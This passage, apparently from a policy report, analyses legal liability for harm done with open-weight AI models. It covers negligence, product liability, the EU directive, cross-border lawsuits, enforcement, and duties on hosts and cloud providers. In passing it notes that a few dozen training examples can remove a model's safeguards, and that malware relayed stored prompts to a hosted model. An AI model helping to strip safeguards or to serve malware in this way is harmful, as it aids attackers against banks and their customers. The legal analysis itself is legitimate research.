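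Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion and a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The last two columns below follow from those figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
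| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest choice for the developer, at $60 million including the expected loss, against $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, so it has a reason to choose that programme over the basic one. But even if courts required the comprehensive programme, a purely self-interested developer would rather spend $60 million on the basic one and its expected loss than $200 million on full compliance. The figures therefore don't support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence also gives a significant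 incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme.

The comprehensive programme is worth adopting under Hand's formula, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. Negligence is the better rule in this example, but it can't make a company with $5 billion take a $200 billion risk seriously enough. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace pre-release regulation, partly because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers.

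### Cause in fact

The victim must next show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. With open weights, she may be unable to prove even that the model was involved, because only the operator has logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets the incentive, because a court can treat the decision to publish the weights as the careless act.

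The availability of other models also makes it harder to show that the developer's model caused the harm. If the South Korean bank hacker could have broken in with GLM-5.3 instead, DeepSeek's model may not have been a necessary cause of the breach, even if the hacker used it for most of the work.

The victim must also show that the developer's specific failure caused the harm. If she claims that the developer tested too little, she must show that more testing would have led it to withhold or change the model, and that this would have stopped the attack. Stronger refusals probably wouldn't have stopped it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes. She avoids this problem if she claims that the developer should have kept the dangerous ability out of the model or not published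 the model, but it is then harder to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

Courts sometimes require less proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects claimants in AI cases to benefit from this.

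California's supreme court went further in 1980, in a case brought by women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. A victim of the Taiwanese intrusion, where nobody could identify the model, might want the same rule, but it would be harder to apply. The DES makers had sold the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do, and download counts don't show which ones attackers use.

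### The criminal's intervening act

American courts don't automatically accept the defence developers will raise, that the criminal and not the company is responsible. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that crime was likely. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001, Florida's supreme court recognised that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

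The anthrax analogy is a poor fit for a general model that a thief used to find unpatched servers, even though giving away something dangerous might seem worse than guarding it badly. Anthrax has almost no lawful use for the public, whereas most people who download a coding model want to write code. Anthrax also kills, and courts are readier to impose a duty when the foreseeable harm is severe. The analogy would suit a model that its developer knew could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

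A claim that the developer aided the crime would be harder still. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided dealers' illegal sales. The case depended on a statute that protects the gun industry and has no equivalent for AI. Even so, publishing the same file for everyone looks much more like making a product that some buyers misuse than like helping a particular hacker.

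### Whether free weights are a product

Product liability concerns defects in what the defendant supplied, and some versions require no proof of carelessness. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. A California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a Missouri appeals court said in 2025 that a ride-hailing app was one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view.

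Product liability also covers only commercial sale or distribution, which makes it harder to apply to weights released for free. Giving something away to promote a business can count as commercial distribution, so a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service is arguably covered, though Ramakrishnan doesn't regard the point as settled. A university that publishes weights purely for research is almost certainly not a commercial distributor. Courts could extend the rule to cover the university, but because product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who put the university's model into a free app could then become liable too.

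To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must identify a reasonable alternative design. One candidate is a model trained without material on attacking computers, if it still does ordinary work well. Another would be a model with refusals that nobody can remove, but researchers haven't yet managed to build one. A victim might argue that offering the model only through the company's servers was a safer alternative, but a court could well see that as a different way of supplying the same model and leave it to negligence law. California's rules are more favorable to claimants, because once the victim proves that the design was a substantial factor in her harm, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

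A developer has a good defence if someone else's later modification of the model created the fault. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis as a result, the university may be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Removing a model's refusals is different because every developer knows people will do it. States vary in how far a manufacturer must guard against foreseeable alterations, so a developer could be liable for harm done with a modified model in one state but not in another.

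### Choi's argument against immunity for openness

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) makes the fullest case that openness should not excuse a developer from liability. It attributes the lack of tort liability for open-source software to ideological commitments, licence terms and the difficulty of enforcing claims against unpaid, scattered and often anonymous contributors. None of these is a legal rule exempting donated code.

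Choi compares code with donated food and blood. At common law, giving food away as charity did not change the donor's liability if the food was bad. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. Since 1996, for example, American federal law has shielded people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) extends the argument to AI models. Choi argues that the idea that openness brings immunity revives the doctrine of charitable immunity. That doctrine once protected institutions such as charitable hospitals from negligence suits, but American courts have largely abandoned it.

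Choi's argument is persuasive within its limits, and even more so for companies that publish weights for business reasons, since they can hardly claim to be charities. But the food analogy fits defects better than misuse. Tainted soup harms the person who eats it, whereas a model used for hacking works as the hacker intends and harms someone else. Choi shows that an open developer should owe the same care as anyone else, but does not settle how much care anyone owes to prevent crimes committed with a useful tool.

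Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants the same standards for open and proprietary models, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. This partly answers the objection that liability would suppress open research. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises that objection to a wider set of reforms, including efforts in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont to codify or expand frontier developers' liability for misuse or modification. But the safe harbour would not protect companies like Alibaba or Meta, and companies publish most of the strong open models that researchers use.

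Others reply that liability would fall on the wrong party. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training and release, product builders control what a system may access, and users control deliberate misuse. Drupal is not responsible when someone runs a fraudulent website on it, but it must handle security flaws in its own code properly.

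Buytaert's principle doesn't absolve the developer, because it covers the decision to release the model. But it is a reason not to make developers pay for all the harm that follows, which is roughly Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. Kierans and colleagues are stricter, citing nuclear operators, who are liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. However, a nuclear operator still controls the plant when an intruder arrives, while a developer no longer controls an open model after releasing it.

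### What a licence can disclaim

Most open-weight models come with a licence that supplies the model "as is" and disclaims the developer's liability. This disclaimer can bind people who accept the licence. An integrator whose product fails because of a weak model may therefore have no claim against the developer for lost profits. A negotiated contract can also require the integrator to reimburse the developer for claims by others.

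A bank customer or hospital patient hasn't accepted the model's licence, so the disclaimer in the licence doesn't defeat their claim. Under American product liability law, disclaimers also generally don't block claims for physical injury, even when the injured person bought the product.

A developer's ban on malicious use may help show that it took some care, though the ban is weak evidence of this if the developer has no means of enforcing it. The ban also gives the developer grounds to complain about a user who breaks it. But a claimant can cite it as proof that the developer foresaw the misuse.

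### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 fixed that date. Earlier products, including every open-weight model behind the attacks of autumn 2026, stay under a 1985 directive that left the status of software uncertain. Courts may have to decide when an updated model counts as a new product.

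The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), cited here as it stood in September 2024, shortly before adoption, expressly makes software a product and lets a person claim without proving fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The opening recitals count providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but the directive does not treat information or "mere source code" as products. A file of weights does nothing until other software runs it, so a developer could argue that it published information. The argument weakens once an integrator builds the weights into an app, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items.

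Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The recitals give some guidance on what is commercial:

- Charging a price is commercial.
- Taking users' personal data in exchange is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability.
- Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself.
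- Supply by a non-profit organisation is in principle not commercial.
- A free product can still be commercial, for instance when a company gives it away in a sponsoring campaign.

A company that publishes free weights to promote its paid service is probably acting commercially, but no court has yet applied these rules. Many open-weight models may also fail the first half of the test because they are not free and open-source software. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute, but most developers keep their training code private and some restrict use.

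The directive helps claimants most with proof. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. For a model, that could include the results of safety tests before release. The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
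2. The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. They matter particularly against a foreign developer, because a developer that ignores a disclosure order makes the claimant's case easier to prove. The claimant must still collect any damages the court awards.

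Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. The original developer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage, and no contract can limit what the injured person may claim.

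The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove causation in fault-based claims under national law. These claims can cover losses that product liability excludes. Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned the directive in early 2025, so the claims follow each country's ordinary rules.

### A bank breach under both laws

Suppose an attacker uses an open-weight model to break into a bank's computers and copies the names and loan records of 40,000 customers. Assume that the developer published the model commercially after 8 December 2026, and that investigators have identified it.

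| Loss | American negligence claim against the developer | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of names and loan data | Probably no duty | Excluded as a privacy infringement |
| Money and time spent guarding against fraud | Usually barred as pure economic loss | Excluded as pure economic loss |
| Money lost to a later fraud | Probably barred for the same reason | Probably excluded for the same reason |
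| Distress | Recoverable only in narrow circumstances | Covered only if it amounts to medically recognised psychological harm |
| The bank's own costs | Usually barred as pure economic loss | Excluded, because only natural persons can claim |

In the United States, most customers would probably lose because they could not show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Ramakrishnan notes that the economic loss rule could complicate recovery even if a hacker emptied a customer's account. A customer who overcame these obstacles would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The developer would point to the hacker's other models and the bank's missing security updates.

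Under the directive, the claim fails earlier and more clearly. The directive provides compensation for the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but the recitals distinguish this from a leak. Customers might have had a claim if the attacker had wiped their family photographs from online storage, but here the attacker only copied the bank's records, which the bank still has.

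A customer with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could claim for personal injury, but she would have to show that the model was defective. That would be difficult if the model worked as a capable coding model should. The presumption for obvious malfunctions would not help her, because the model did what its user asked.

She has a better claim against the bank. European data protection law lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that broke the rules on protecting their data, and the directive does not affect that right.

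### A patient harmed by an integrator's product

Suppose a company builds an app for people with diabetes on the same open-weight model. The app tells a user to inject ten times her correct dose of insulin, and she ends up in hospital. She has a physical injury, there is no criminal to blame, and she knows which company sold her the app.

In an American court, the integrator would owe her a duty of care, and a product liability claim is plausible if the state treats apps as products. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction like this one should get a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The proposal would not cover a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, where she would have to show what the company did wrong.

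Her claim against the model's developer depends on where the fault arose. If the original model also recommends the dangerous dose, the developer may be liable for careless testing. If only the integrator's fine-tuned version does so, the developer has a strong defence.

In Europe, a court would probably presume that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She could recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain where national law allows it. The integrator is liable for the whole app, including a free model inside it. If the developer supplied the weights commercially and they caused the defect, she can claim the full amount from either the developer or the integrator. If the developer supplied them outside any commercial activity, the directive gives her a claim only against the integrator. Other companies may also be liable when a manufacturer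 is outside the EU.

### Bills that would change American liability

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of a developer doesn't depend on whether anyone pays for the system.

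The bill would remove the main obstacle in the bank example, because it counts financial and reputational injury as harm. It also covers defects that make a system dangerous under reasonably foreseeable misuse. But customers alleging a design defect would still generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bank itself might recover nothing, because the section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies.

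The bill would not make a developer strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, a term it limits to changes the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Developers know that users remove models' refusals, so a victim could argue that removing them is not a substantial modification. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. If a court can't reach the developer, the bill would let it hold the company that deployed the system liable instead.

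According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would give claimants four years to sue and would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which may raise due process objections. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

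The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

States have acted mainly on narrower problems. California now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights. Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. That law would help the diabetic patient more than the bank's customers, because the developer of a model used for hacking would blame the hacker rather than the AI.

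## Bringing a foreign developer to court and collecting a judgment

A victim with a strong claim can still get nothing if no court has power over the developer or the developer owns nothing the court can seize. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone suing a foreign developer for harm done with its open weights.

The closest cases concern conduct other than releasing open models. In August an Alibaba shareholder sued the company for allegedly misleading investors about its military status and its use of other companies' AI models, according to Law360's *Alibaba Investor Says E-Com Giant Hid China Military, AI Risks*. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing MiniMax, a Shanghai company that publishes open weights, but their suit concerns Hailuo, its hosted image and video service. The MiniMax case has already tested several steps that someone harmed by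 an open-weight model would also have to go through.

### Whether an American court has power over the developer

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. A company based elsewhere must normally have chosen to do business in the state where the victim sues, which American lawyers call purposeful availment, and the claim must arise from that business or relate to it. Three Supreme Court cases show how this works for products:

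- ***Asahi* (1987).** A Japanese company made a valve for a Taiwanese tyre tube, and a motorcyclist with that tube crashed in California. The justices split over whether it was enough that Asahi knew its valves would reach the state. Eight of the nine agreed that it was unreasonable to make Asahi defend itself there, because by then the only remaining dispute was with the Taiwanese company.
- ***J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011).** An English company's metal-cutting machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The company sold across the United States through a distributor, but no more than four machines had reached New Jersey. The worker lost, although no single line of reasoning had a majority.
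- ***Ford v. Montana* (2021).** Ford had to defend lawsuits in Montana and Minnesota because it sold and serviced the same models there, even though it had first sold the cars in question elsewhere.

Uploading weights to Hugging Face resembles *Nicastro*, because the developer knows that Americans will download the model but hasn't targeted any particular state. The victim's living in a state doesn't change this, since the Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that jurisdiction depends on the defendant's own links to the state. Uploading alone therefore probably doesn't give a state's courts jurisdiction over the developer.

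Courts have disagreed about when foreign online businesses can be sued in the United States. In *Voodoo SAS v. SayGames LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a French game maker's suit against a Belarusian rival that had no American office. In *Shirokov v. Ardatovskiy* (2025), the same court refused to dismiss a case against defendants who had "made regular sales to U.S. customers". Also in 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian shopper sue the Canadian company Shopify for allegedly installing tracking software on his phone, even though Shopify treated shoppers everywhere alike.

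The Shopify ruling weakens the defence a developer might raise that it offers the same file to the whole world. But Shopify had allegedly dealt directly with a device it knew was in California. The developer of an open-weight model has no such contact with a computer that somebody else uses the model to hack.

In May 2026 a federal judge in California found that the court had jurisdiction over MiniMax's parent company. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the decisive fact was an application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark. The court could count that application because copyright is federal law. When a foreign defendant isn't subject to jurisdiction in any state, a federal court hearing a federal claim may consider its contacts with the whole country.

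Negligence and product liability are normally state-law claims, so a hacking victim couldn't use that rule and would need to show that the developer had enough contacts with a single state. The AI LEAD Act would help by creating a federal claim and requiring foreign developers to name an American agent to receive legal papers. Congress has some freedom here because the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. PLO* (2025) that the Constitution limits federal courts less strictly than state courts when they hear claims against foreign defendants.

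| What the developer does | Effect on a state-law claim by a victim in that state |
|---|---|
| Only uploads weights to a global site | Probably not enough |
| Sells access to its hosted model to customers in the state | Strong if the hosted model caused the harm, arguable if a private copy did |
| Licenses the weights commercially to a company in the state | Strong if that company's product caused the harm |
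| Registers an American trademark | Weak on its own, because it is aimed at no particular state |

The victim's best argument in the second row is that the developer served the state's market for the same model, just as Ford had served the market for its cars. The developer would reply that Ford's customers were driving the cars in that state, whereas a hacker ran the weights elsewhere and the victim never used them.

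### Courts that look to the place of harm

European rules are easier for victims. Under the Brussels I Regulation, a victim can sue over a tort in the courts of the place where the harmful event occurred. In a 1976 case about French mines that had polluted the Rhine and damaged Dutch plant nurseries, the EU's Court of Justice decided that this place can be either where the act occurred or where the damage did. A patient harmed in Germany could therefore sue the French developer Mistral there, even if Mistral had not specifically targeted Germany.

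The regulation's tort rule covers only defendants based in the EU. For a Chinese or American developer, each EU country applies its own jurisdiction rules. Germany's also let claimants sue where the harm occurred. Financial loss is harder to locate, and EU judges have often refused to treat the country where a claimant holds a bank account as the place of damage when nothing else connects the case to it.

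South Korean courts can hear a tort claim if the harm occurred in Korea, unless the defendant could not have foreseen harm there. A Korean bank customer would probably find it easier to sue a Chinese developer in Korea than in California, where the developer could cite *Asahi* and argue that the dispute has little to do with the United States.

### Delivering the papers

The claimant must next serve the defendant, which means delivering the complaint in a legally valid way. If both countries belong to the Hague Service Convention, she normally sends it to a central authority in the defendant's country, which in China is the Ministry of Justice. The ministry can refuse if it thinks service would infringe China's sovereignty or security. France, by contrast, accepts service by post.

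American claimants used to avoid the delay by asking judges to let them serve Chinese companies by email. Two appeals courts have now barred this for companies with known addresses. Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* describes a December 2025 ruling in a case brought by the owner of the "Baby Shark" song against sellers of counterfeit goods. The Hague Service Convention does not list email as a permitted method, and China has objected to service by post. The ruling did not affect a judgment against 49 sellers whose addresses the owner couldn't find, because the convention doesn't apply to them. The result may also differ in Hong Kong, which has not objected to postal service.

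In May 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago reached the same conclusion about email and reversed a lower court that had refused to cancel a default judgment (one against a defendant who never responded), according to IP Update. By September a Chinese seller had filed a class action to void thousands of similar judgments, according to *Chinese E-Commerce Sellers File Class Action* (2026), a press release from the law firm Cross-Border Counselor LLP. A claimant who takes a shortcut in serving court papers can therefore win quickly but have the judgment cancelled years later.

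Specialists told the film studios that serving MiniMax could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. In December 2025, three months after the studios sued, the judge threatened to dismiss the case for delay. MiniMax's American lawyers then agreed to accept the papers, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (2026) reports. A company that wants American customers has reason to cooperate, but a laboratory that only publishes weights could wait to be served through the Ministry of Justice.

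A claimant can also avoid the convention by serving a defendant's officer or authorised agent inside the United States, if it has one.

### Evidence held in China

The claimant's expert can test an open-weight model directly, but the safety tests, training records and internal messages that would show carelessness are probably on the developer's computers in its home country.

The Hague Evidence Convention lets a court request evidence held abroad. China fulfils a request for documents before trial only if the request clearly lists the documents and they are directly and closely connected with the case. A claimant who doesn't yet know which safety tests exist will struggle to list the documents about them.

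American judges can also order a party to produce documents without using the convention, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1987. But under China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, companies need official approval to give foreign courts data stored in China. The developer may have to choose between a fine at home and penalties in America, where the judge can let the jury assume that the missing documents were damaging. That threat works only if the developer appears in court to defend itself, since one that stays away has already accepted losing there.

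An American host such as Hugging Face may hold some of the evidence. A South Korean claimant can ask an American federal court to order the host to produce records for use in Korea, though American privacy law restricts access to the content of private communications.

### When the developer belongs to a state

Foreign states are immune from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act applies. The act also protects state agencies and companies in which a state directly owns a majority of the shares. It doesn't protect privately owned developers such as Alibaba, even if the government subsidises them. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon models, could probably claim immunity.

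A claimant would most likely rely on one of two exceptions:

- **Commercial activity.** A state can be sued over acts of a kind that private businesses carry out, if they have enough connection with the United States. An act abroad qualifies if it has a direct effect there. Licensing a model to customers looks commercial. But an attack by a stranger who modified the weights may not be a direct effect of publishing them.
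- **Torts.** A state can be sued for injury, death or damage to property in the United States. Courts have generally required the whole wrong to take place there. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected an American's computer in Maryland with spyware, because part of the wrong occurred abroad.

The tort exception is therefore of little use against a state laboratory that trained and released its model in its own country. It would also fail against most foreign government hackers, even if investigators had identified them beyond doubt.

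### Missouri's judgment against China

Missouri's pandemic lawsuit shows that a claimant can get far through these steps without being paid. In April 2020 the state sued the People's Republic of China, the Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies. A judge dismissed the suit on immunity grounds. A divided appeals court revived only the claim that the defendants had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because it regarded hoarding as commercial activity.

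None of the defendants responded, and on 7 March 2025 the judge entered the default judgment in *Missouri v PRC* (2025). Missouri's expert had estimated more than $8 billion in past and future lost tax revenue, up to 2051, and antitrust law tripled this to about $24.5 billion. Associated Press' *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (2025) reports an interest rate of 3.91 per cent, which adds nearly $1 billion a year. There is no public report that Missouri has collected any of it.

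Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains why Missouri will probably never collect its judgment against China. A foreign state's immunity from seizure is broader than its immunity from suit. Missouri can seize only a defendant's property, so it can't take farmland owned by a Chinese company that wasn't a defendant. If the defendant is the state itself, the property must also have been used for the commercial activity behind the claim. Missouri would have to find assets in America that China had used to hoard masks, which rules out Treasury bonds.

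The act gives less protection to the property of separate state agencies, here the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But Missouri had served these two by email, which was probably invalid. In November 2025 it asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, not including these two. Missouri may have lost its most promising targets for collection by serving them by email.

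Missouri also seems to have misread the timetable. Its Attorney General's Office said a legally required waiting period had ended, but according to Transnational Litigation Blog, that period starts only after the defendants have been sent the judgment.

On 31 August 2026 two defendants, Hubei province and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked the American court to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government. They argue that the court had no jurisdiction over them and that the judgment interferes in foreign affairs. Missouri says they are too late. The rules require such a request within a reasonable time, and they waited almost 18 months, but being served by email gives the academy at least a serious argument.

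The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that a court in Wuhan has accepted a suit by the city government, the virology institute and the academy against Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general. The plaintiffs reportedly want 356 billion yuan (about $53 billion), more than twice Missouri's judgment.

A judgment in the Chinese suit would be about as hard to collect, since Missouri probably has no property in China that could be seized. The larger danger, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit*, is that if American courts let Missouri seize protected Chinese state property, China's immunity law would let its courts respond in kind, perhaps against US government property. The US government therefore has its own reasons not to want Missouri to succeed.

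### Collecting from a private developer

A judgment against a private company is easier to enforce than one against a foreign state, because sovereign immunity doesn't protect the company's property. An American claimant could pursue its bank accounts, its shares in an American subsidiary, its trademarks and the money that American customers owe it. A company with a substantial paid service in the United States may have all of these. But users of free model weights owe the developer nothing for them, so a claimant could not have intercepted any payments from Airbnb or DoorDash.

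If the developer's assets are abroad, a court there has to recognise the judgment. China has no treaty with the United States on this, but its courts can recognise a foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity. In 2017 the Wuhan court that is now hearing the case against Missouri enforced a Californian judgment in a private business dispute. The court relied on an American court's earlier enforcement of a Hubei judgment against a helicopter maker. Chinese courts have also recognised South Korean judgments.

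Chinese courts can refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, the defendant was not properly summoned, or recognition would harm China's public interest. They also generally won't enforce damages beyond the actual loss, which would remove two thirds of an award like Missouri's. A judgment on an ordinary injury claim with proper service has some chance of being enforced, but a judgment that a leading national AI company endangered the world by publishing its model would probably have much less.

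Default judgments are particularly hard to enforce in Hong Kong and Singapore, where many Chinese companies keep assets. Courts that follow English common law usually enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. Selling products in that country is not enough. A developer with no American assets may be safer ignoring an American lawsuit than defending it, because defending the claim on its merits counts as submission.

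Judgments are easiest to enforce across borders within the EU. An EU country will normally enforce another member's judgment without a separate recognition procedure, so a German patient who won a judgment against Mistral in Germany could collect in France. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention extends recognition to Britain and a few other countries, but neither China nor the United States has joined. The convention excludes privacy cases, and its tort rule covers only physical injury and damage to tangible property. The rule also requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment, and a developer that trained and published its model at home could argue that its act took place there.

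The simplest way to avoid these problems is to sue the developer in its own country. Service is then domestic, and no court has to recognise a foreign judgment. In China, however, the claimant would have much weaker powers to demand documents than in the United States, and would be asking local judges to rule against a company that the government may want to protect.

A default judgment still has some value because the claimant can try to seize the developer's earnings if it later opens an American office or signs American customers. A company that plans to expand may prefer to defend itself or settle, and MiniMax has chosen to defend itself.

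### Extradition and police cooperation

Criminal law is mostly useful against the operator. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and publishing a general-purpose model is not obviously a crime in either.

Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. China's extradition law and Russia's constitution forbid it, and France and Germany generally extradite their citizens only to other EU countries. The United States and Britain do extradite theirs. South Korea has an extradition treaty with China, but if the bank hacker is a Chinese citizen living in Guangdong, China could not hand him over. China could prosecute him itself, but South Korea would then have to share its evidence and accept a trial it didn't control.

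Police can ask for evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally requests help from another. South Korea and the United States both have mutual legal assistance agreements with China. A 2018 Chinese law forbids companies there to give evidence directly to foreign investigators without official approval, so Korean police can't simply ask a Chinese AI reseller for its logs. Hong Kong has its own agreements, so police would have to make a separate request for evidence from the hacker's server there. Requests often take months, and a reseller may have deleted its logs by then.

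A suspect who travels abroad is easier to arrest. In 2018 Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

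## Placing duties on companies within the country's reach

Investigators may never identify the operator, and the developer may own nothing that a court can seize. A government can still regulate companies within its jurisdiction, as well as the institutions that attackers target. Most will obey because they have licences, offices or customers to lose. But a duty only helps if the company can see or change something that affects the harm.

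| Party | What it controls | What it can know | Duty that could change its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download host | Whether its site offers the file | Who uploaded the file, and sometimes who downloaded it | Remove a named model and its recognisable copies |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Access and filters | Requests, answers and payments | Check customers, watch for abuse and keep logs |
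| Cloud provider that rents out computers | The rented machines | Who pays, but seldom which model runs | Identify customers and act on warnings |
| Importer | Whether to sell the foreign product | What the manufacturer discloses | Compensate people whom a defect injures |
| Integrator | The choice of model and what it may do | The exact version and how the product used it | Test the product, record versions and keep logs |
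| Attacked institution | Its own systems | Its own weaknesses | Install updates, monitor systems and report breaches |

### Hosts and cloud providers

A download host can delete a file within minutes of learning that it is dangerous. It can block exact copies by their hash, and a lineage test could find altered copies under new names. But the host cannot see what people do with the file after they download it. A duty to act on a notice about one model is therefore realistic, but a host could realistically be required to keep every dangerous model off a site with millions of them only if someone else did the testing.

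A company that runs models for customers can do much more because it receives every request. The LameHug malware, for example, kept sending the same stored instructions to Qwen through Hugging Face's service. A host that looked for identical prompts from many accounts might have detected it. Such monitoring takes some privacy from honest customers, and attackers can move to a host in a country that does not require it.

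The largest hosts currently promise little testing. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Its documentation now states that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves customers to assess the risks. A duty to publish test results would make it harder for hosts to leave that assessment to customers.

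Hosts may also have some leverage over developers. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A large host could ask for safety tests or a promise to cover victims' claims in that agreement, though Moonshot could refuse.

A cloud provider that only rents out computers knows much less. According to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and other countries to identify their end users. The rule's stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to close a way around limits on American chips, and does not include preventing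 misuse of models. The records could still help police trace an operator who rents a machine. They would not help trace the hackers Google described, who ran open models on cloud networks they had broken into, because the records would name the victim.

### The measures against DeepSeek's app

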